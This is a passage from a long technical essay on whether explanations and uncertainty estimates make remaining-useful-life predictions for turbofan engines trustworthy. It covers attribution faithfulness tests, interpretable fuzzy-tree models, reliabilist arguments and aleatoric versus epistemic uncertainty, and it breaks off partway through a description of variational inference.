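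Explanations also depend on the settings of the method that produces them. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, explained an N-CMAPSS network whose input windows held 20 channels and 160 time steps, or 3,200 cells. To make SHAP feasible, they grouped neighbouring readings into segments and tried five ways of blanking a segment out. SHAP gave the same explanation every time for the same input when they replaced the segment with zeros, but never did when they used random noise or the segment's own mean. They also tested whether similar windows received similar explanations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. SHAP scored 0.23 with zeros and about 0.03 with noise. An engineer could not tell from the finished heat map which replacement the software had used.

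### Testing the maps on simulated engines

The important property of an attribution is faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model used. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues measured it on C-MAPSS in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (October 2026). They trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a small transformer on windows of 30 flights, with labels capped at 125 cycles. On FD001, the simplest subset, the root-mean-square errors were 18.7 cycles for the convolutional network, 15.5 for the LSTM and 16.1 for the transformer. These scores are unremarkable, but the team wanted typical models to explain.

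They then computed Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps for the LSTM and attention maps for the transformer, on 40 test engines. In the deletion test, they ranked the cells of each window by the size of their scores, set the top-ranked cells to zero, and recorded how far the predicted RUL moved. Because they had rescaled every sensor, zero is that sensor's average over the training engines. If a map has found the readings the network relies on, deleting them should change the prediction a lot. The insertion test starts from a window of zeros, restores only the top-ranked cells, and measures how far the prediction still is from the original.

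The team also checked the stability of the maps. They added slight noise to the readings, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each sensor's normal spread, and recomputed the maps. In a second test, they trained the LSTM again from a different random start and compared the two networks' maps of the same engines. Both comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the cells in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

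| | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after deleting the top 20% of cells | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Gap left after restoring only the top 20% | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation under sensor noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation between two trainings | 0.63 | 0.56 | not measured |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention weights should serve only as a visualisation, not as a way to identify a sensor. The advice about sensors is sound, since their attention map gives every sensor on a flight the same score. But the gap between 35 and 13 cycles exaggerates how much less faithful attention is, partly because the attention figure comes from a different network. Deleting the top 20 per cent of an attention map also blanks six whole flights out of 30. Since wear changes slowly, the neighbouring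 flights carry nearly the same information, so the network could lose the flights it relied on most and still recover much of its estimate from the rest.

The test also favours occlusion, which scores cells by setting them to zero and so does the same thing as the test in smaller patches. In addition, a window with a fifth of its cells set to average values is unlike any engine in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a prediction may shift in this kind of test simply because the network has never seen such an input. The study does not include a comparison with randomly chosen cells, which would have shown how much of the 35 cycles comes from this effect.

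When the team repeated the deletion test on FD002 and FD004, which each have six operating conditions, occlusion moved the predictions by 61 and 52 cycles, respectively, and Integrated Gradients by 42 and 35. Those figures come from one LSTM and 20 engines per subset.

### What changes when the network is retrained

The correlations of 0.56 and 0.63 between trainings matter more to a maintainer than the deletion scores. The two LSTMs had the same design and learned from the same engines, differing only in their random start. Yet the ranking of cells in one network's map accounts for only about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the other's (the square of the correlations). When an airline retrains its model every few months, the explanation for an engine's estimate could shift from exhaust temperature to compressor pressure, even if the engine has not changed and the estimate has barely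 moved.

Both maps could still be faithful, because several sensors respond to the same wear and two networks can reach the same estimate from different readings. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports that deep networks learned different features when the random seed or the order of the training data changed, and attributes this to the networks rather than the explanation methods. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that, for any binary classifier, one can construct another that assigns the same label to every input but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

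An attribution describes one network and does not directly measure the engine's condition. Researchers lose sight of this. In *LioNets* (2021), an explanation identified the fourth sensor as the main reason for a low turbofan life estimate of 25 cycles. When the researchers lowered that sensor's recorded values, the prediction rose to 33.6, and the paper concludes that they "managed to extend the lifetime of the component". They had changed only the network's input, and altering a real engine's temperature record would not change when the engine fails.

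Stability under noise is useful, but less so than a score of 0.98 suggests. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as informative if it rules out some way the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already rules out. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is a smooth function, because one can change the function in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there without affecting its predictions on any finite set of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast it can change, or evidence that it is stable near the input. A map that changes little under sensor noise is weak evidence of such stability, and suggests that the explanation would also hold for slightly different readings from the same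 engine.

SHAP also has difficulty with engines because their fuel flow, shaft speed and exhaust temperature are closely linked. Günther and colleagues show that when inputs move together, SHAP scores can depend on the model's predictions for combinations that never occur. Switching an engine's inputs to their actual values one at a time can pair take-off fuel flow with an idling shaft speed, and the network's predictions for such combinations contribute to the score.

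A maintenance engineer who chooses a model for its stable explanations may get a poor predictor. In *Through the Lens of Explainability*, Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues compared three neural networks that predicted how many runs industrial furnaces had left before a failure. The convolutional network had the largest error, 36.6 runs compared with 9.6 for the best network. Yet its explanations were the most stable, changing less than half as much as the others' when the input shifted slightly.

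### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

If explanations of black boxes are this fragile, one answer is to stop using black boxes, as Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

The first is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the network completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original, so every explanation departs from the network somewhere. One that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that always reproduces the network's output may do so from different inputs. For example, an explanatory model could predict RUL well from an engine's age when the network uses only temperatures.

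Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires opacity. She argues that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared quantities, so people who accept the risk of a black box usually gain little accuracy. Her evidence comes from a maintenance project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The large gains came from understanding the results, which exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

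She adds that people often know something the database does not contain. In a hangar, a mechanic may know that an engine spent the last month flying from a sandy airfield. A readable model lets the mechanic see that the estimate does not account for sand, and which component to judge more harshly. With a black box, the mechanic cannot tell how much to adjust the estimate, or whether the network has already picked up the effect through another sensor.

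Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that explanations can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning. Doctors' accounts of their own judgements often don't match how they reached them, yet colleagues rely on those accounts. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. They judge an explanation by whether it helps users predict how the output would change with the input, and they cite experiments in which it did. They concede that such explanations cannot reliably reveal when a model depends on a false clue.

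Rudin's "must be wrong" argument is weaker against attributions than against the substitute models she mostly has in mind. "Setting these readings to average raises the estimate by 15 flights" is true of the network even though it doesn't reproduce the whole network. But people infer more from such a statement than it establishes. Rudin proposes calling these results summaries or trends instead of explanations, which seems right for maintenance reports.

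Her claim about accuracy is empirical, and her examples come mostly from criminal justice, healthcare and energy. Whether it holds for engines depends on how accurately an interpretable model can predict RUL.

### A turbofan model that engineers can read

Henry and colleagues built a fuzzy tree in November 2026. For each flight, it takes the average cruise reading from each of 13 sensors and processes these averages through four levels. At the lowest level, small groups of rules each use three sensors to estimate the efficiency and flow capacity of five components. The second level turns these estimates into a damage index between 0 and 1 for each component. The third combines the indices for each of the engine's two shafts, and the fourth converts the two shaft values into a remaining useful life (RUL).

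A typical rule at the lowest level sets the high-pressure compressor's efficiency modifier to −0.00186 if the temperature at the compressor outlet is high, the pressure in the bypass duct is low and the pressure at the burner outlet is medium. Lower values mean more wear. "Fuzzy" means that a temperature can count as partly high and partly medium. The model then averages the rules, weighting each by how well it fits. The whole tree has 411 rules.

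The researchers fitted the lowest level of the tree to the simulator's true component health, froze it, and only then trained the top of the tree to predict RUL. If they had trained the entire tree on RUL, the value labelled "compressor efficiency" could have been as meaningless as the features of a deep network. They also withheld the engine's age. When every engine in a dataset runs to failure, age alone is a strong clue to remaining life, and a model could score well without detecting any wear.

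The table sets the tree's error on N-CMAPSS beside figures that Henry and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Test engines | Error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 333 | All fault types | 11.5 |
| Small neural network | 10,631 | Closest match to the row above | 8.2 |
| Convolutional network | 1.03 million | Standard split | 12.5 |
| Larger convolutional network | 4.09 million | Standard split | 6.2 |
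| Fuzzy tree | 333 | Engines with several faults | 8.4 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 169,401 | A subset | 7.3 |

The studies differ in their inputs, test engines and caps on RUL, and the tree's cap makes its error look smaller against studies that used none. Even so, the best deep network has little more than half the tree's error, so on this evidence Rudin's claim does not fully hold for turbofans. Some of that gap is unrelated to interpretability, because the tree uses only cruise averages and no data from climb or descent.

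An experiment within the study gives a better measure of the accuracy lost to interpretability. Henry and colleagues replaced the fixed damage layer with one trained to predict RUL, which made the component indices meaningless but left the rest of the tree unchanged. On engines with several faults, the average error fell from 8.1 to 6.8 cycles. Comparing the two versions engine by engine gave a difference of 2.1 cycles, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 3.3. Keeping the indices meaningful therefore increased the error by one to three flights. An airline that books engine changes weeks ahead might well accept that to know which part to repair.

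The tree can identify that part only some of the time. The researchers tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each of the ten health values. Both health values for the high-pressure compressor and one for the low-pressure turbine clearly passed their tests of diagnostic accuracy, and three other values passed narrowly. No combination worked for the fan or the low-pressure compressor, probably because the engine's controller holds fan speed steady during cruise, so a worn fan changes fuel flow and temperature in ways that other faults also do.

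When the team trained the tree without the set of engines that had only fan faults and then tested it on them, the error rose to 19.6 cycles, and the estimates were dangerously long. Henry and colleagues describe this failure as legible because the damage index stops rising partway while the engine keeps deteriorating. That is clear to someone who knows when each engine failed, but a mechanic looking at a single engine would see a moderate damage index and a long estimate, each following correctly from readable rules. The mechanic would have reason to doubt the estimate only if someone had told them that the model cannot detect fan wear.

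Such a tree would also be hard to build in practice for a real fleet. Its lowest level was trained on component health values that the simulator supplied for every flight, whereas airlines have only what a workshop finds when it opens an engine.

### Physics as a route to interpretability

Physics-informed models combine a network with physical knowledge, and researchers often present them as interpretable for that reason. In their review, Braun and colleagues found that interpretability was among the most frequently claimed benefits and the least substantiated. Several studies claimed it only because the model contained some physics. Others showed that the network's internal values formed neater clusters for different faults, which does not explain how the model arrived at a prediction.

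How much an engineer can understand about a network depends on where researchers use physics in building it. If they use a physical simulator only to generate training data, the finished network is as opaque as any other. If they add a penalty during training for breaking a physical law, the network will tend to obey that law, but the engineer still can't see how it reaches its answers. Building a constraint into the network's structure gives a firmer assurance that the network will obey it. An engineer may then know for certain that estimated damage never decreases, but not why the estimate is 0.6 today.

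The arrangement that is easiest to interpret limits the network to a small task and uses an equation to make the forecast. In one gearbox study in the review, a machine-learning model estimated how much of a gear's surface had pitted, and a physical equation for pit growth then calculated the cycles left. A mechanic can check the estimate by opening the gearbox and measuring the pitted area. If the estimate is correct, only the published equation and its few constants remain to be questioned. When a physical model feeds a network instead, the last step is a black box.

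Hamilton and Ali propose a related approach that combines networks with explicit logical rules. Engineers could also use these rules as automatic checks, since a prediction that breaks a rule points to a fault in either the model or the rule. Hamilton and Ali also explain why the industry did not simply keep its old rule-based systems, which were inaccurate and raised many false alarms.

### Judging a single prediction

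Suppose the network estimates that the engine at the gate has 40 flights left, and the maintainer wants to know whether to believe it. An attribution cannot directly show whether the estimate is right, because its formula contains only the network, the readings and the baseline, not the engine's true remaining life. In the earlier example, the scores sum to −70 because the network predicted 40 instead of 110. The sum would be the same whether the engine had 40 flights left or 10, so a badly wrong network gets as complete an explanation as a good one. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks.

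An explanation helps when the maintainer can compare it with something they know independently, as in the earlier case of the drifting temperature probe. If the estimate depends heavily on an input that should matter less, they have reason to distrust the model. In *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023), for example, SHAP scores showed that the number of cycles an engine had already run had a significant effect on a predicted RUL. An engineer who saw this could reasonably suspect that the model was partly estimating age instead of wear, and would know to be careful with its estimate for an engine that had aged unusually well or badly.

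This kind of check works better for rejecting a prediction than for confirming one. A score on an irrelevant sensor is a warning sign, but a prediction with sensible-looking scores can still be off by 30 flights. The network may have used the right temperature and given it the wrong weight, or the engine may have a fault that its sensors barely register. Interpretable models have the same limit. An engineer can follow every rule in the fuzzy tree and confirm that the rules imply 40 flights, but the tree gives no range around that figure and does not show how often engines with similar readings failed much sooner.

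## The argument that uncertainty estimates can stand in for interpretability

A maintainer who cannot use an explanation to judge an estimate of 40 flights might do better to ask how far off the network tends to be in similar cases. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) methods are meant to answer that by attaching a probability distribution or an interval to a prediction, so that the maintainer sees 40 ± 13 flights instead of 40.

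Nemani and colleagues write that the black-box nature of deep learning is "clearly at odds with the need for trustworthy prognostic algorithms", and that "UQ can remediate this drawback". The drawback could be the opacity itself, in which case UQ would make up for missing interpretability, or the conflict with trustworthiness, in which case UQ would only make an opaque model safer to use. Their supporting argument fits the second reading: planners who know the uncertainty can schedule repairs with confidence instead of relying blindly on a single number. They also write in their introduction that UQ and interpretation "should ideally be performed together", which would be odd advice if one made the other unnecessary.

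Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) waver similarly in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. They call uncertainty a "complementary" form of transparency in the abstract and an "alternative" one in the introduction. They want uncertainty estimates because a person can understand why a model behaved as it did and still not know whether the model is wrong.

### Three versions of the claim

These passages run together three claims that need different evidence:

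- Uncertainty estimates replace interpretability, so a network that has good ones needs no explanation.
- Uncertainty estimates do part of the work people wanted from interpretability, namely showing when to rely on a prediction.
- Uncertainty estimates add something different, so a maintainer needs both.

Replacement is hard to defend for maintenance, because an interval does not identify the failing part.

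The claim that uncertainty adds something different has the most support. Fan writes in *Position Paper* (2025) that, in medical AI, explanations do not capture how reliable a prediction is, while uncertainty estimates lack an intuitive explanation. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) that some participants at a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers held the same view. Bhatt has since co-written a paper on AI in the professions that, according to Flynn's summary in *Beyond Quantification* (2025), calls for more than numerical uncertainty. But an airline that agrees both are useful may still have to decide whether to use a network that offers only one, and the partial claim bears directly on that decision.

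### The partial claim, premise by premise

The argument for it runs as follows.

1. A maintainer must know how far they can rely on a given prediction.
2. Explanations of deep models do not reliably show this.
3. A network can output a measure of its own uncertainty.
4. The measure is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies.
5. The uncertainty rises on unfamiliar cases.
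6. Maintenance rules and people decide better with the measure than without it.

Therefore uncertainty estimates can do the part of interpretability's work that consists in showing a maintainer when to rely on a prediction.

Few people would dispute premise 1, which is about what the job requires. A planner can use the standard rule from decision theory, which Bhatt and colleagues describe: for each action, multiply the cost of every outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the action with the lowest total. Suppose a failure in service costs ten times as much as removing the engine today, and the next convenient slot is 30 flights away. Waiting then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of failure before the slot is below 10 per cent. For an estimate of 40 ± 13 flights that chance is about 7 per cent, so the planner waits. For 40 ± 30 it is about 26 per cent, so the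 planner removes the engine today. Neither decision requires the planner to know how the network works.

Premise 2 is partly mathematical, since attributions add up equally well whether the estimate is right or wrong. It is also partly empirical, and the experiments Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which explanations helped users, count somewhat against it. The premise is also in tension with the conclusion, because if explanations never showed when to rely on a model, uncertainty estimates cannot replace them for that purpose. The argument is best read as saying that people asked for interpretability partly to know when to rely on a model, and that UQ addresses this need more directly. If premise 2 were false, uncertainty estimates could still show when to rely on a model, but so could explanations.

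Premise 3 is an engineering matter and is easy to satisfy. A programmer can add a second output to almost any network, though there is no guarantee that the new number is meaningful. *Second Opinion Needed* gives a practical reason to start with uncertainty estimates. It leaves models of cause and effect in medical AI to the future, but treats the ability to say "I don't know" and abstain as something developers can add today.

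Premises 4, 5 and 6 are empirical, and each may hold for one network, fleet or group of mechanics and fail for another. Bhatt and colleagues call calibration a precondition for using uncertainty as a form of transparency, because a badly calibrated model gives its users false information. According to Nemani and colleagues, premise 5 matters more in prognostics than in engineering design, because models in service more often have to extrapolate to operating conditions missing from their training data.

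Premise 4 is also too weak. If a fleet's engines have anywhere from 0 to 200 flights left, all equally likely, a model that gives every engine the same interval of 5 to 195 is perfectly calibrated, because the interval contains the true figure 95 per cent of the time. But the model is useless because it doesn't distinguish between engines. For the argument to work, the estimates must also be sharp, meaning narrow enough to separate one engine from another. Bhatt and colleagues describe how doctors might start overriding a cancer model every time because its 95 per cent intervals are so wide that they can't rule out early-stage disease in many healthy patients.

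### Reliability without understanding

Even if all six premises hold, someone might object that nobody should believe a result without knowing how it came about. Philosophers can answer with reliabilism, the theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from that machine makes it more likely that the next will be good, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a bad machine.

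Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted this idea to computer simulations, which perform far more steps than anyone could check. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman's theory does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement, and name four sources of evidence:

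- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree;
- the record of past successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the account to medical AI. They argue that if a program reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, staff are justified in trusting its dose without following the calculation. A mechanic could make the same argument for trusting an RUL network.

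In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) requires more of a reliable system than a high test score. The system must tend to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases and fit what is known in the relevant science. He discusses a 2016 network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an area under the ROC curve of 0.954, and denies that its developers had any justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their facial features. The bearing networks that scored almost perfectly on familiar bearings would fail the requirement about the range of cases.

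Reliabilism concerns how a process performs over many outputs, but a maintainer has one engine to deal with. A network that is badly wrong for five engines in 100 may count as reliable, but the maintainer still needs to know whether this engine is one of the five. Uncertainty estimates could supply that information. *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don’t know*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma, states this need in its title.

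One difficulty for computational reliabilism is that the procedures used to justify trust in a simulation may themselves be opaque or faulty. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation that depends on a random-number generator whose numbers are not random. They ask researchers to show that each procedure is reliable in turn, but admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. In maintenance, the chain has a fairly natural end, because someone can measure a worn blade or record the flight on which a test engine failed.

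Durán and Jongsma also concede that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis. Of two doctors who both put safety first, one might give antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Similarly, engineers with a well-calibrated estimate of a 7 per cent chance of failure must still decide whether that risk is acceptable.

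Researchers also disagree about responsibility. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that people cannot take proper responsibility for the workings of an opaque system, and so cannot have well-founded trust in its results. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that they can, even without full transparency. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners they could not fully explain. The comparison applies only partly to a mechanic who signs an aircraft back into service relying on a network, because somebody at the scanner's manufacturer can explain how it works, and nobody can explain the network in the same way.

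Other critics want systems to be checked properly. *Response* (2026) argues that Durán and Jongsma neglect methods that safety-critical fields already use, and calls for rigorous validation and transparent performance figures. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* insists that the people who run or use a system may not simply assume it is correct. Reliabilists can accept both points, since their theory depends on this sort of evidence.

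### The comparison with medicines

Another defence of black boxes builds on the case of aspirin. Doctors have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Defenders conclude that careful testing deserves more trust than a convincing account of why something should work. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that some writers go further and call the preference for interpretable systems a possible "lethal prejudice", because it may reduce accuracy. The paper itself argues that clinicians may reasonably want an interpretable system even when a black box is more accurate.

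Unexplained predictions are harder to justify for engines than unexplained treatments are for patients. Doctors accept unexplained treatments because nobody understands the body well enough to do without them. Engineers understand much more about how a turbofan works, and they would not accept a bridge design justified only by the fact that similar bridges had stayed up. They understand less about how fast a particular engine will wear, which is why airlines want learned models.

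Drug trials also provide evidence that RUL networks lack, because they test one fixed molecule on many patients with a named condition. An airline may retrain its network every few months, and has very few failures to test it on. Regulators could still limit a network's approval to the engine types, routes and faults that its tests covered, as they limit a drug's approval to a named condition.

### Knowing how sure and knowing why

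Some critics would object that knowing how sure a model is is different from knowing why it gives its answer. Suppose a network predicts that two engines each have 40 ± 13 flights left. The first has a worn compressor, and the second has a healthy compressor but a drifting temperature probe. The identical intervals don't show that the first engine needs to go to the workshop while the second needs a new probe.

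This defeats the claim that uncertainty replaces interpretability. A defender of the partial claim can accept this and reply that the interval was only meant to show how far to rely on the estimate. That reply assumes that how far to rely on an estimate is a separate question from why the model produced it. The two are not entirely separate, because a model's reasons are also evidence about its reliability. A bearing network that was 99 per cent confident would have looked well calibrated on bearings it already knew. An engineer who saw that it was recognising individual bearings would have trusted it less, but would not have learned this from the confidence figure. Opacity therefore makes it harder to judge how far to rely on an estimate, even when the model reports its uncertainty.

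Some methods try to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Bhatt and colleagues mention CLUE, which identifies the inputs responsible for a model's uncertainty. If the drifting probe had widened the interval, CLUE might have pointed to the exhaust temperature, and the mechanic would have known what to check. But the mechanic would then be using an explanation again, and would need to know whether it was faithful to the network.

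### The same black box

The other objection is that the same black box produces both the prediction and its uncertainty estimate, so an engineer who cannot check how the network arrived at a prediction of 40 also cannot check the ±13 attached to it.

Durán and Jongsma make a version of this argument about explanations. A program that explains a black box may produce an attractive heat map, they argue, but the user has no reason to believe the map unless that program is transparent too, so the problem has only moved. The same reasoning applies to an uncertainty estimate. In later work, Durán adds that it is "epistemically circular" to justify an output by appeal to the functions that computed it, and using a network's own uncertainty estimate to justify its prediction comes close to that.

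The best reply is that engineers can check calibration without access to the network's weights. They take engines whose failure times are known, compare each time with its predicted interval, and calculate the share that fall inside, called the coverage. For 95 per cent intervals, the coverage should be close to 95 per cent. Explanations have no equivalent test, because nobody can observe how much a sensor "really" contributed to an estimate. Researchers rely instead on proxies such as deleting readings. Uncertainty estimates have a clear advantage on this point, and the regress ends because engineers can check them against recorded failures.

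If the true coverage is 95 per cent, measuring it to within two percentage points takes about 456 independent engines (0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96/0.02)²). Safety decisions usually depend on smaller probabilities. Checking that engines with a stated failure risk of 1 in 1,000 fail that rarely takes thousands of cases, as it does for dangerous misses.

The engines must also resemble the ones the airline will fly. Suppose a network's 95 per cent intervals contain the true RUL for 98 per cent of engines with compressor faults, but for only 68 per cent of those with fan faults. Its overall coverage then depends on the proportion of engines with each fault.

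| Share of engines with fan faults | Coverage of the "95 per cent" intervals |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 83% |
| All | 68% |

An engineer who tested the network on a set with 10 per cent fan faults would find it perfectly calibrated. In a fleet where half the faults were in the fan, 17 in 100 of the same network's intervals would miss instead of five. Even in the test set, the 95 per cent figure was wrong for every engine with a fan fault. Calibration depends on the population of engines as well as the network, so a good result on one population does not by itself carry over to another.

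Writers on both sides of the debate recognise this. Bhatt and colleagues advise developers to match their validation data closely to the conditions of use, and say that a hospital's model should ideally be trained on data from that hospital's own patients. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. But Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that fewer than 4 per cent of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals validated their models on outside data, and that even fewer included UQ.

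Nemani and colleagues acknowledge that representative run-to-failure data are scarce in prognostics. An airline with too few records to trust an opaque network on its past performance is also limited in how well it can check the network's uncertainty estimates. If it had the records, it could measure the network's errors directly. The uncertainty estimates would then be useful for distinguishing between engines, so that a planner with two estimates of 40 flights would know which to act on.

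Premise 5 partly addresses this problem. If the intervals widened whenever an engine was unlike those in the test set, the planner would get a warning when the calibration check no longer applied. An engineer can test for this by withholding a known fault from training and checking whether the intervals widen for engines with that fault, but can't run the test for a fault that nobody has recorded.

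## Two kinds of uncertainty and how a neural network estimates them

An interval of 40 ± 13 flights can be wide because engines with these readings fail at different times, or because the network learned from too few such engines to tell when they fail. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and the two need different remedies.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability or noise that more data of the same kind would not remove. An exhaust temperature probe reads a little high on one flight and a little low on the next, so engines with different amounts of wear can produce the same reading. Future loads add further uncertainty. If the airline might put an engine on either long or short routes next month, its readings so far cannot determine how fast it will wear, no matter how many past engines the network learned from. *Benchmarking Machine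 Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026) also mentions changes in the outside air and fuel composition.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. Suppose only two training engines had a worn fan, and both showed the same pattern of readings, but one failed 25 flights later and the other 50. Many networks would fit those two records, and their predictions for the next engine with a worn fan would differ. Records of 50 more fan failures would remove most of the disagreement. Nemani and colleagues also count errors from inaccurate training data as epistemic. If a network learns from a simulator that wears turbines out too slowly, it will overestimate their remaining life, and records from real engines could correct that.

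An engineer has reason to collect more failure records or set the estimate aside when the epistemic part of the uncertainty is large. More records will not reduce the aleatoric part, so if that part is large, the planner has to choose a maintenance date that allows for the spread in failure times.

### Noise that a better sensor would remove

An airline can reduce some aleatoric uncertainty by buying a better sensor, although Nemani and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "irreducible by nature" and give sensor noise as the typical example. Suppose noise in the temperature probe contributes a standard deviation of 5 flights to an estimate, and future loads contribute 4. The variances sum to 25 + 16 = 41, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±13 flights. A probe with half the noise would cut the total to 6.25 + 16 = 22.25 and the interval to about ±9. Barry-Straume and colleagues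 allow for this case by calling aleatoric uncertainty irreducible "unless better measurement instruments or experimental controls reduce the observed variability".

That exception makes the boundary hard to draw. Nemani and colleagues list missing inputs as a cause of epistemic uncertainty, and in their illustration a model's uncertainty falls sharply once it receives the second of two relevant quantities. But an accurate second temperature probe would also be a missing input, and adding it would remove the uncertainty caused by the old probe's noise, which they call aleatoric. A network trained without the second probe cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Its training data contain engines with the same readings but different remaining lives, so its estimate of the noise includes that scatter, no matter how many engines it is trained on.

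Defining the two kinds relative to a fixed set of inputs resolves this, and the phrase "more data of the same kind" does so. Noise from the old probe is aleatoric because measuring more engines with that probe would not reduce it. Uncertainty about future loads is likewise aleatoric for a model without the flight schedule, but an airline could remove part of it by adding next month's schedule as an input. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) takes this view and treats additional types of measurement as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A large aleatoric figure therefore means that more records from the same sensors will not help, though other kinds of input might.

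### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

The simplest way to get a distribution from a network is to give it a second output. For each window of readings, the network produces a mean RUL, μ, and a variance, σ², which define a Gaussian curve. Researchers proposed this in 1994. Basora and colleagues call such a network a heteroscedastic neural network, meaning that the noise can differ between inputs.

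Training data contain the true RUL, y, but no true variance to compare the second output with. The loss function gets around this by rewarding the network for giving a high probability density to the RUL that actually occurred. For one window, leaving out a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

Suppose the estimate is off by 10 flights. With σ = 5 the loss is 1.61 + 2.00 = 3.61, with σ = 10 it is 2.30 + 0.50 = 2.80, and with σ = 20 it is 3.00 + 0.13 = 3.13. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Training on many similar windows therefore pushes σ towards their typical error.

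This method was the fastest to train of those Basora and colleagues tried, at 1.4 hours per run. But the variance output can interfere with learning the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so for the same 10-flight error it is 16 times smaller at σ = 20 than at σ = 5. If the network assigns a large variance to difficult windows early in training, it then learns little more about them. Basora and colleagues cite evidence that such networks give worse means and overconfident variances. They also discarded two of their ten runs because the training curves were abnormal.

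Changes to the loss also change what the output means. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* gives windows with fewer than 30 flights left a weight of 2.5, and those with 30 to 80 left a weight of 1.5. If some readings fit 20 flights and 40 flights equally well, the best mean under this loss is 27.5 instead of 30. This caution may be sensible, but the curve can no longer be read directly as a probability distribution. The paper describes learned aleatoric uncertainty as unexplored on C-MAPSS, although the survey by Basora and colleagues had already listed studies that estimated it there.

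A larger limitation is that the network has a single set of weights. For an engine with a worn fan, it outputs a variance extrapolated from other faults, and that variance doesn't reflect how different the weights might have been if the network had been trained on other engines. The other methods address this by using many sets of weights.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Suppose a model with a single weight, w, calculates RUL as 100 − w × (rise in exhaust temperature), and training gives w a mean of 2 flights per degree and a standard deviation of 0.2. After a rise of 10 degrees, the estimate is 80 flights, and uncertainty about w contributes a standard deviation of 2 flights. After a rise of 30 degrees, the estimate is 40 flights and the contribution is 6. Training on more engines would reduce the uncertainty about w,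 and so the epistemic part of the estimate's uncertainty, but would not affect sensor noise.

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the weights w after seeing the training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The prior, p(w), is how plausible a set of weights is before we look at the data, and p(D | w) measures how well those weights fit the data. Calculating p(D) would mean summing over every possible setting of 187,000 weights, which no computer can do. Sampling methods avoid that sum, but according to Nemani and colleagues, even an advanced one has handled only hundreds of weights.

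Variational inference settles for an approximation, q(w), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight with its own mean m and standard deviation s. Training then looks for the values of m and s that minimise

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E[ln p(D | w)],

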